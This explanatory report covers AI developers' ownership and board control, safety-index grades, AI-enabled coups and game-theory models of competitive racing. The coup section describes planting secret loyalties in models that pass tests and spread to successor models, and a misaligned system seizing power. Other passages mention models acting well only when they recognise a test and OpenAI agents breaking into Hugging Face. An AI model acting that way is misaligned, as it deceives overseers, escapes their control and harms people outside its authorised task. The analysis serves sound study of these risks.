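| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, with 11 directors | 6 |

Musk has the firmest control. SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026 and listed its shares on 12 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The May filing described in Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put his voting control at 85.1%, before the company sold shares to the public. An investors' letter quoted by Fortune (2026) puts it at 79%, with 42% of the equity. Either figure is enough for him to win every vote. According to SpaceX's amended prospectus, his Class B shares let him elect a majority of the board. Only Class B holders can remove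 him as chief executive or chairman, so his removal would require his own votes.

Zuckerberg, Page and Brin rely on a similar arrangement, in which their shares carry ten votes each and ordinary shares carry one. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind but has no comparable power over Alphabet. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release against its executives' wishes.

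OpenAI's structure looks more restrictive. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the non-profit Foundation kept control and about 26% of the equity. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) points out that Microsoft owns slightly more but does not appoint the board. However, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to supervise. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) names the two exceptions as Zico Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. An agreement with California's attorney general required the Foundation to add a director who was not on the company's board, and Christiano joined on 9 September 2026, six weeks before the deadline.

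The Foundation also has a financial reason to avoid decisions that would hurt the company. At the end of 2025, it held shares in the company and rights to further shares worth about $167 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

Even a board that is willing and legally able to remove a chief executive may fail if the staff oppose it. In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

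Anthropic has a more unusual arrangement, which divides power between its founders and a trust. The founders jointly hold one Class F share with 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and each has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express. The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one Class T share and elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it created the trust because the law lets directors of a public benefit corporation weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public.

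The trust is better protected against investors than against Anthropic's own staff. Under the rules in force in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Mowshowitz finds that in the 2026 structure, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees have special shares for such votes, mostly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

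The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts this shared control with Musk's control of SpaceX. Four of Anthropic's seven founders could stop a decision by Amodei, while no shareholder could stop one by Musk. But the seven have worked together for years, and each would lose billions of dollars if the company fell far behind.

### What the safety grades measure

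The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, grades nine developers twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities and whether employees can safely report problems. Seven experts then gave grades from A to F in six areas. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged those six results.

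| Company | Overall | Score out of 4.3 | Safety framework | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
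| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Some of these differences are large. Anthropic publishes the standing instructions it gives its models and a detailed account of how they should behave. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure there that links a dangerous test result to a release decision. Other differences are too small to mean much. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, so a slightly higher grade from one reviewer could have put it level with Anthropic.

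The last column, existential safety, covers preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The companies' shared failure matters more here than their ranking. Anthropic and OpenAI are 1.3 grade points above the companies with an F but 2.7 points below an A. The reviewers call the industry's efforts here "entirely inadequate".

The method has several weaknesses. The institute relies mostly on what companies choose to publish and cannot check whether it is true. It can't grade how well companies protect their models' parameters from theft, because they rarely disclose that. Reviewers may weigh the indicators as they like, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Evidence collection ended on 3 June 2026, before incidents such as the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

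The institute's own views also affect the grades. One indicator gives credit for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute organised, and another gives credit for answering the institute's questionnaire. Mistral, which finished last, told AFP that the method does not suit a developer of open models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That objection is fair for indicators that reward control over a model after release, but a developer of open models can still publish a safety framework. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores also do not certify how safely any particular model behaves.

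SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates only the companies' published risk policies. In its July 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The top two companies are the same in both assessments, and xAI is the lowest of these five, but Meta and Google DeepMind are in the opposite order. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators to grade safety frameworks. Both organisations rate even the best company well below an adequate standard.

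### Taking power without many helpers

A careful company could still misuse what it built. People who seize power have always needed many others to obey them, and those others can refuse. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to take over the government, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the soldiers, officials and engineers whose cooperation a coup now requires.

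A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. A president might use drones and police robots, and the head of a company might replace its research and security staff. Each replacement could look like an ordinary way to save money until too few people remained to resist.

Someone with access to a model's training could also give it a secret loyalty. The model would behave normally in tests and daily use, but work for that person when an opportunity arose. If it helped to train later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them. An army that bought the model would rely on software that secretly served someone else.

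In the third case, a few people have abilities that nobody else has. Senior staff or officials could keep an advanced model to themselves and use it for weapons development, planning, persuasion and cyber attacks. This is easier if one developer is far ahead, or if it lets only a handful of its people use its best system.

Voting rights are a poor guide to this danger. Six directors may have to agree before OpenAI's Foundation can act, but a much smaller group of engineers might be able to alter a model during training. The rules on who may change or instruct an internal model, and who checks the records, matter at least as much as share ownership.

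### Could rivals, courts and governments stop it?

In late 2026 several developers had nearly equal models, so anyone who tried to seize power with one company's AI would have faced opponents using another's. Companies also depend on outsiders for chips, electricity and data centres. Governments can act quickly too. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US order that made Anthropic switch off its top models in June 2026 came within days of Claude Fable 5's release.

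These limits make a coup by a single company unlikely for now. They would weaken if one developer built a long lead internally, hidden from rivals. Courts are also slow, and took almost six months to rule on the merits of the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. A government can restrain a company, but a president or general might also try to take power, and could use the same emergency powers to get the company's AI.

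Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several groups outside the company. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised model could not disable all of those systems. Giving more people access to a model that is good at cyber attacks raises the risk of misuse. Giving access to a legislature, a court's technical staff and a few competing companies would reduce the concentration of power with less of this risk than a public release.

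A coup of this kind would also require the plotters to trust their AI completely, because if many people supervised it, the plotters would again depend on people who might refuse. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would therefore make it very easy for a misaligned system, one with aims of its own, to take power for itself.

### If nobody can control the system

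Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour they like, but they do not set its aims directly and have no reliable way to check them afterwards. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test looks the same from outside as one that always behaves well. The problem gets worse when a system does work that its developers can't check. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with methods like today's would escape control no matter who built it. More optimistic researchers answer that developers have so far made models more obedient as well as more capable, and that AI can help supervise AI.

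How much the developer's identity matters depends largely on how much of the risk comes from carelessness. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30%, with 24 points from a technical problem that no company can solve in time and six from carelessness. A developer that made no careless mistakes would reduce the risk only to 24%. If the shares were reversed, the same developer would reduce it to 6%. The poor grades for existential safety show that no company has a convincing plan for the harder case, where most of the risk is technical, but they don't show which case is closer to the truth.

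A careful company might at least recognise that it could not control its next system, and stop. That would prevent a catastrophe only if the companies a few months behind it stopped as well.

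## Why might competition make developers less careful?

Competition can push a developer to take more risk even if its managers fear a catastrophe as much as anyone does. Testing a model and fixing the problems that tests reveal takes time, staff and computing power. A rival that skips some of this work may release its model first and win customers. The careful developer then has a reason to skip some too, which puts the same pressure on the next company. Economists call this a race to the bottom. Every company can end up taking risks that none would have taken without competitors.

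The strength of this pressure depends on how much the winner gains, how dangerous the technology is and what the rivals know about each other. Several researchers have built mathematical models of these conditions. They had to assume most of the numbers, so their models cannot predict the chance of a catastrophe. The models are more useful for working out when a company can be careful without falling too far behind its rivals.

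### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides only once how careful to be. The model has five rules:

- There are n teams, and each has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
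- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster.

Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. µ measures how much capability matters compared with caution. If µ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can match the strongest by giving up half of the safety scale. If µ is 10, giving up all its safety closes only a tenth of the gap.

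Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Under this assumption, all teams face the same decision. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a safety level that no team would want to change while the others keep theirs.

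Imagine that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
2. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, because its own AI gives it s on average and a rival's gives it s × (1 − e). The expected gain is therefore ε × s × e/µ.
3. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.

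The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

*s = µ/(en)*

if µ is below en. If µ is higher, even the first cut costs more than it gains, and every team chooses complete safety.

With µ = 0.5 and enmity e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.25, so the risk of disaster is 75%. Five teams choose 0.1, and the risk is 90%. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while a cut in safety improves its chances as much as before. Lower enmity reduces the risk. At e = 0.5, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk falls to 50%.

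### Why knowing the rivals can raise the risk

Now suppose that every team knows every capability. The strongest team wins, but its lead over the second team, ∆, limits how careful it can be. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by going just below s − ∆. That would give the second team about s − ∆, compared with s × (1 − e) if it let the leader win. The leader is secure as long as the second of these is at least as large, so the highest safety level it can afford is

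*s = ∆/e*

or complete safety if ∆ is larger than e. With n random capabilities between 0 and µ, the average gap between first and second is µ/(n + 1). The average safety level is therefore µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is no larger than e.

The table shows the risk of disaster under the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues. It includes a third case, in which each team knows only its own capability.

| Teams | µ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
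|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Teams that know nothing about anyone's capabilities have to choose their precautions for an average race. A leader that knows the capabilities can see how far behind its rival is, and the gap is usually small. With two teams, µ = 0.5 and e = 1, the average gap is only 0.17. The informed leader is more careful than an ignorant one would be when the gap is above 0.25, which happens in a quarter of races, and less careful in the rest.

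The last row shows a larger effect. When capability matters a lot, uninformed teams have no reason to cut safety, because a small cut would seldom change who wins. But two informed teams may discover that they are almost level, in which case a small cut would decide the race.

The leading AI companies were also nearly tied in late 2026, and a leader with such a small lead would have almost no room for caution under these rules. But each company knew less about the others than public rankings suggest, because some models were unreleased.

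The result depends on the team with the highest score always winning. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck to the model, with two countries competing for a dangerous military technology. Countries compete less when they discover a large gap between them, but cut safety sharply when they discover they are close. If small leads almost always decide the race, the cuts in safety outweigh the reduced competition, and public information is more dangerous than private information. When luck matters more, public information is safer, because a close rival can't count on winning by cutting safety a little more.

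A country may also take risks because it overestimates its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the first atomic bomb, which American scientists hurried to build partly because they feared a German one. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. Research on new AI methods also depends a lot on luck, so it would be unwise to keep developers ignorant of each other based on the 2013 result alone.

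### When rivals can respond to each other

Real developers can change their plans many times during a race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. The firms face no danger while the more capable one stays within what that knowledge can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

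Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Suppose that a year at full speed raises a firm's profits by 30% and lowers its rival's by 20%, and that safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. Ignoring compounding, profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both move only as fast as safety knowledge allows. For simplicity, assume also that the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far the firms go beyond the safe limit.

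If that risk is below 5% a year, the only stable outcome is for both firms to race. Each would earn more on average by racing than by pacing, whatever its rival did, because the extra five percentage points of growth would outweigh the danger to its profits.

Between 5% and 15%, racing and pacing are both stable. The firms would be better off if both paced, but a firm that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. If it slowed to the pace of safety knowledge, it would lose half a year of progress every year, or 15 points of profit growth, and its rival would soon catch up and keep racing. Above 15%, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is no longer stable and only pacing is.

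In general, the two limits are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α is the growth a firm gets from its own full speed, β is the growth it loses to its rival's full speed, and g is the speed of safety knowledge as a share of full speed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which is about human players, uses a game with a similar pattern, in which careful and careless play are both stable at intermediate levels of risk.

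A moderate danger can therefore do more harm than a great one. In the example, firms facing a 4% risk of disaster each year would race, and the chance of a disaster within ten years would be about a third. Firms facing a 16% risk would pace themselves and could avoid the danger altogether. So a safety technique that made racing less dangerous, but not safe, could encourage firms to race. But Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress in safety knowledge makes pacing easier, because firms that keep to the safe limit then give up less growth.

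The reassuring result at high danger holds only if both firms know how great the danger is, which nobody has measured for advanced AI, and start close to what safety knowledge can handle. If they are already far beyond it, even a complete pause leaves them in danger for years while safety research catches up, and in the model they would then rather keep racing. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to rivalry between countries, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models directly.

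### Does secrecy make the race more dangerous?

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide a new capability until they release it. A firm that has promised to pace itself could secretly go at full speed and build a lead before its rival noticed. The longer the rival would take to find out, the more tempting this becomes.

The greater the danger, the longer the delay firms can tolerate in seeing each other's progress. Suppose the firms in the earlier example discount future profits by 12% a year. At a risk of 6% a year, the formula implies that they can keep pacing themselves only if each sees the other's progress within about 17 months. At 10%, the delay could be nearly eight years. If the risk is below 5%, they would not pace themselves even if they saw each other's progress immediately, and above 15% they could do so however long the delay.

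Openness therefore helps in this model, whereas in the 2013 model it usually made things worse. The two models involve different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their rivals are before making a single, final choice. They can then judge how careful they can be and still compete, but they can't react if a rival cuts corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can see what its rival is doing and speed up in response, so the rival gains less by cutting corners.

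This suggests that a public ranking of AI developers could increase the pressure to cut corners, because it shows who is ahead but not how carefully they work. Letting outsiders inspect unreleased models and report how fast each company is moving could reduce that pressure.

However, inspection does not always help. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), considers firms that can stop only once, and permanently, and that suspect their rival may never stop. If trust is low enough, both firms race until the disaster happens. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, detecting a stop somewhat faster can make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop first. Stopping early becomes safe again only when detection is faster still.

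### How much of the race comes from the prize?

A developer has two reasons to go faster than would be best for the industry. One is the prize for winning, such as a dominant share of the market. The other is that a catastrophe would hurt every developer, but each considers only its own loss when deciding how fast to go. Gan tries to measure the two separately, using his model of the period in which AI takes over AI research.

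In Gan's main scenario, three laboratories race through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their combined value would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6%. It would do this by limiting the share of computing power each laboratory may spend on making its models more capable.

The difference comes from how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before each side accepts it. The industry as a whole loses 0.25% of the value of the final result by waiting a month, so under the common rule the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total danger by at least that much. A single laboratory counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, so it requires three times as large a reduction, 0.75%. Its fear of losing the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points to that requirement. A racing laboratory therefore waits only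 if a month's delay reduces the danger by about 8.3%, 33 times what the common rule requires.

The table shows what happens when Gan removes either reason or both. The duration in the third row comes from applying his formula to the research share he reports.

| Case | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories race for the prize and ignore the danger to each other | 18 months | 75% |
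| Speed no longer helps to win the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Each laboratory counts all the danger its own research creates | 37 months | 33% |
| A common rule removes both reasons | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the reward for speed closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if this is done first, but only the remaining 39% if laboratories have already started counting the danger they create for each other. The average of the two figures is 65%. The order matters because the two causes strengthen each other, since a laboratory that ignores most of the danger will also take more risk to win the same reward.

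More competitors would also make the race shorter and more dangerous. Two laboratories would take about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four or five would take less than 15 months, with an 81% chance. If only one of three slowed to the pace of the common rule, the others would slow somewhat but keep racing, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 57%.

Gan also finds that requiring more safety work is less effective than it looks, because laboratories would use part of the added safety to race faster. If every laboratory raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. He therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, to leave the race unchanged.

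### What if every laboratory published everything?

Gan's most surprising result is that if every laboratory published its findings about capabilities immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule without enforcement. No laboratory could get ahead, so speed would not help any of them win the prize. Each laboratory's research would also bring forward the arrival date and the danger for everyone in the same proportion, so each laboratory would weigh the two as the industry as a whole would.

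This is far from what developers do now. Even those that release open-weight models can keep their training methods secret, and any delay or secrecy restores part of the incentive to race. Foreign rivals could also use the published findings. Gan's model leaves out the cost of making discoveries, so it doesn't show who would pay for research that gave nobody an advantage.

All of these results depend on numbers Gan assumed. He took the 18 months, the three companies and the 75% from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research, then adjusted the effect of speed on the prize until the model produced that share. The prize therefore plays a large role in a laboratory's refusal to wait mostly because of how he set up the model.

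If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the common rule would reduce it to about 4%, and the prize would account for 44% of the gap on average. If the chance at full speed were below about 12%, no setting for the prize could make the laboratories race as fast as Gan assumes.

The common rule also nearly halts capability research, leaving laboratories only 0.06% of their computing power for it. If the rule could delay the result by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%. The benefit of delay also depends on how much safety research achieves. Gan assumes that one year of it removes almost two-thirds of the danger at every later stage. If it achieved nothing, moving slowly would only prolong the danger, and in his model even the common rule would not slow development down.

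### Does safety always cost speed?

In the 2013 model, a team loses one unit of its score for every unit of safety it adds. This assumption is too pessimistic for some safety work. Training an AI system to avoid harmful replies can also make it more pleasant to use. An AI agent that reliably follows instructions needs less supervision, so a company whose staff spend much of their time checking AI work may be able to move faster by taking more care.

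Other safety work has no such benefit. A company might spend a month testing whether a finished model could help someone make a biological weapon. The test delays the release, and most customers would not notice any difference in the product. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that competition can discourage safety work even when it doesn't slow a company down, if spending the same money on something else would add more speed.

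### Is there really one prize?

So far, competition in AI has had no single winner. Leads have been short, and many businesses pay more than one developer. If coming second is almost as good as coming first, enmity is low and teams have less reason to cut corners on safety. In the model, with an enmity of 0.1 and µ = 0.5, two teams would choose complete safety if they knew neither their own capabilities nor each other's. If they knew both, the risk of disaster would be about 19%.

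Developers may keep racing even when the prize is smaller. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line, but profits rise with capability, and firms still race when the danger is low. In Gan's model, halving the effect of speed on who wins lengthens the race from 18 months to 29 and reduces the risk from 75% to 49%. Askell and colleagues also expect companies in an endless race to hurry when the gaps between them are small. A company with a large lead has less reason to give up safety for speed.

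The rewards companies expect from winning may matter more than the rewards they would actually get. A company that believes the first owner of an automated AI researcher will gain a lead that rivals can't close has a reason to race for one, even if rivals would catch up within months.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a certain market size, firms compete to reach AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value. Competing can still make sense for an individual firm, because staying out would not protect it from a disaster caused by a rival. They also find that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

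### Does concern for other people slow developers down?

Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about losing their own profits, and Gan assumes that laboratories ignore harm to outsiders. These assumptions may make the modeled firms more reckless than real people would be. An AI company's managers would suffer in a catastrophe too, and many of its employees chose the work because they worried about its dangers. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that took harm to society into account would find it easier to pace themselves.

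But concern for humanity can also make a race more intense. In the 2013 model, enmity is how bad it would be for a team if a rival succeeded *safely*, and high enmity leads to less caution. OpenAI's founders feared that a rival could use AGI to become a dictator, and someone with that fear has high enmity for unselfish reasons. A manager who cared only about a comfortable salary might mind coming second less.

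Developers also disagree about how dangerous AI is, though these models mostly assume that they agree. The company that thinks AI is least dangerous has the least reason to slow down. Its more worried rivals then face an opponent that may never stop, the kind Fudenberg and Koh describe in *Racing to Ruin*.

### Do customers and courts reward safety?

Drug companies also gain a lot by being first, but they do not usually compete by selling untested medicines. Askell and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. Customers avoid a product they think is dangerous, or pay less for it. An accident damages the company's reputation, victims can sue, and the government may respond with stricter rules.

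Suppose a developer could earn an extra $500 million by skipping a month of tests, but doing so would raise the chance of a serious failure by two percentage points. If the failure would cost it $10 billion in lost customers and damages, skipping the tests adds $200 million in expected costs and is still profitable. If the failure would cost $50 billion, skipping them adds $1 billion, and the company should do the tests even if a rival does not. Strong enough penalties can therefore stop competition from driving developers to cut back on testing.

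Askell and colleagues doubted that such penalties were strong enough for AI. Customers have trouble judging how safe a complex model is before something goes wrong. The developer may not know either, since nobody can test every possible input or fully explain why a model gave a particular answer. A company that underestimates the danger will spend too little on reducing it, however much its customers value safety.

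Many victims of unsafe products are not customers. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars because of a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians as well as Volkswagen's customers. Likewise, a paying customer of an AI company could use its model to break into a hospital's computers. Microsoft asked for regulation of facial recognition partly because a company has little financial reason to prevent misuse if it does not have to pay for the harm.

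A company also cannot pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion, about Anthropic's value at its listing, built an AI with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm to society would be $100 billion, but the shareholders could lose at most $1.5 trillion, so their expected loss would be $15 billion. They would have no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the danger, although society would gain from spending up to $100 billion.

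Regulation can fill some of these gaps, but Askell and colleagues warn that regulators would need detailed technical knowledge and could be too slow. Companies might also move to countries with weaker rules.

Customers also sometimes punish caution. The Pentagon excluded Claude partly because the model might refuse to cooperate. A business will pay more for an AI system that does not leak its data or delete its files, because those failures would hurt the business itself. It has less reason to pay for tests that protect strangers, and it may leave if safeguards block too many of its requests.

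Market pressure works best against frequent, visible failures that hurt the buyer. It is much weaker against a rare catastrophe, because the customers who would switch to a competitor and the company they would sue might no longer exist. Askell and colleagues add that if one AI system could suddenly put its developer far ahead, the developer might care little about what customers thought. Customers have even less influence over a model that a company uses only for its own research, because they may not know it exists.

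## Has competition made developers less careful in practice?

Competition has clearly changed what developers promise. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each made some of their precautions depend on what rivals do. It is harder to tell how much competition has changed their behaviour. Developers have shortened tests and published safety information late, often while trying to keep up with a rival. But in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also accepted delays for safety.

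### A race game with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han in July 2026, studied how people behave in a race. Participants played in pairs. In every round, each player chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe choice moved the player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, and tied players shared it.

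Players also earned points in every round. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) later repeated the game with language models, and the table gives the amounts they list in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

| Player's choice | Points if the rival chooses safe | Points if the rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

An unsafe choice always earned more at first, whatever the rival did. At the end, a winner who had chosen unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk of losing everything, which Fernández Domingos and Han set at 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner who had done so in half the rounds faced half that risk. A loser kept the points from each round and faced no risk.

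Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, so that they could not adjust them to fit the results. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected each person's attitude to risk, measured in a separate test, to predict unsafe choices. But players made unsafe choices about equally often at the two risk levels, and their attitudes to risk made no clear difference.

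The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. In the strongest one, the odds that a player would choose unsafe were 80% to 90% higher if the rival had done so in the previous round. A player who would otherwise have chosen unsafe half the time would then do so about 65% of the time.

The effect in the paper's title, that people take more risks when they fall behind, has weaker support. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was ahead reduced that player's odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Players who had just chosen unsafe did not become more careful when they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their main predictions had failed, so a new experiment would be needed to confirm them.

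The rules of the game also encouraged this behaviour. In a nine-round race at the highest risk level, a player who chose unsafe once against a rival who never did would win the whole prize and have only a 10% chance of losing it. Only winners could lose their points, so a player who was behind had little to lose by taking risks, whereas a company that trails its rivals has no such protection from a catastrophe.

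The experiment also cannot show whether competition made people take more risks than they would have taken alone, because every participant faced a competitor and only the level of risk varied.

### The same game with language models

In August 2026 Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the game and added races with three to five players. They first tested the models with 41 questions about the rules, the state of the race and the likely payoffs. A model could do well on the rules and still make mistakes about the state of the race or the payoff of a choice. Giving a model the correct arithmetic, or changing the labels for the two choices, could change how it played.

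The models also differed greatly from one another. Two models with similar overall rates of unsafe choices could respond differently to a rival's move or to falling behind. Adding competitors did not consistently make the models more or less reckless. Pham and colleagues limit their findings to the models and instructions they tested.

Neither experiment is strong evidence of how companies behave. A developer has safety staff, lawyers and a board, and it can lose customers or be sued. It also rarely faces a plain choice between "safe" and "unsafe", because nobody knows exactly how much danger another month of testing would remove. The human results do suggest checking the companies' record for whether developers lower their standards after a rival does.

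### What safety frameworks say about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it later rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. The revised policy says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed and announce the adjustment, and it would still have to keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to everyone and limit how much its own precautions could achieve.

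Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 describes its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, and says that the company's own use of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google's reason was similar to OpenAI's, that precautions protect society only if every relevant developer takes them. But OpenAI set conditions for using its exception, while Google's wording would let it wait for its rivals without any particular event to justify the delay.

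Anthropic went further in February 2026, when a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its 2023 promise to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The promise had already had exceptions, including a 2024 footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. According to Time, Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders think both that it is ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

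Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic also gave reasons less related to competition. It had found it harder than expected to tell when a model had become dangerous, and governments had not introduced the rules it had hoped for.

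Those other reasons could explain why Anthropic wanted more flexible standards, but not why it would promise to delay only if it was ahead. Competition is the only plausible reason for that condition. The condition weakens the promise a great deal, because leads among the top developers have usually lasted only weeks.

When several companies have clauses that let them loosen their safeguards if a rival does, one company's loosening can give all the others a reason to follow. OpenAI's clause requires it to stay stricter than the rival, but this limits the effect only if outsiders can check which company's safeguards are stricter.

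The frameworks can also become stricter after an accident. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had already learned that its model Astra might have reached the critical level in cybersecurity, and that another of its models had broken into Hugging Face.

### Shortened tests

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. Employees later told The Washington Post that the company had fit the main safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

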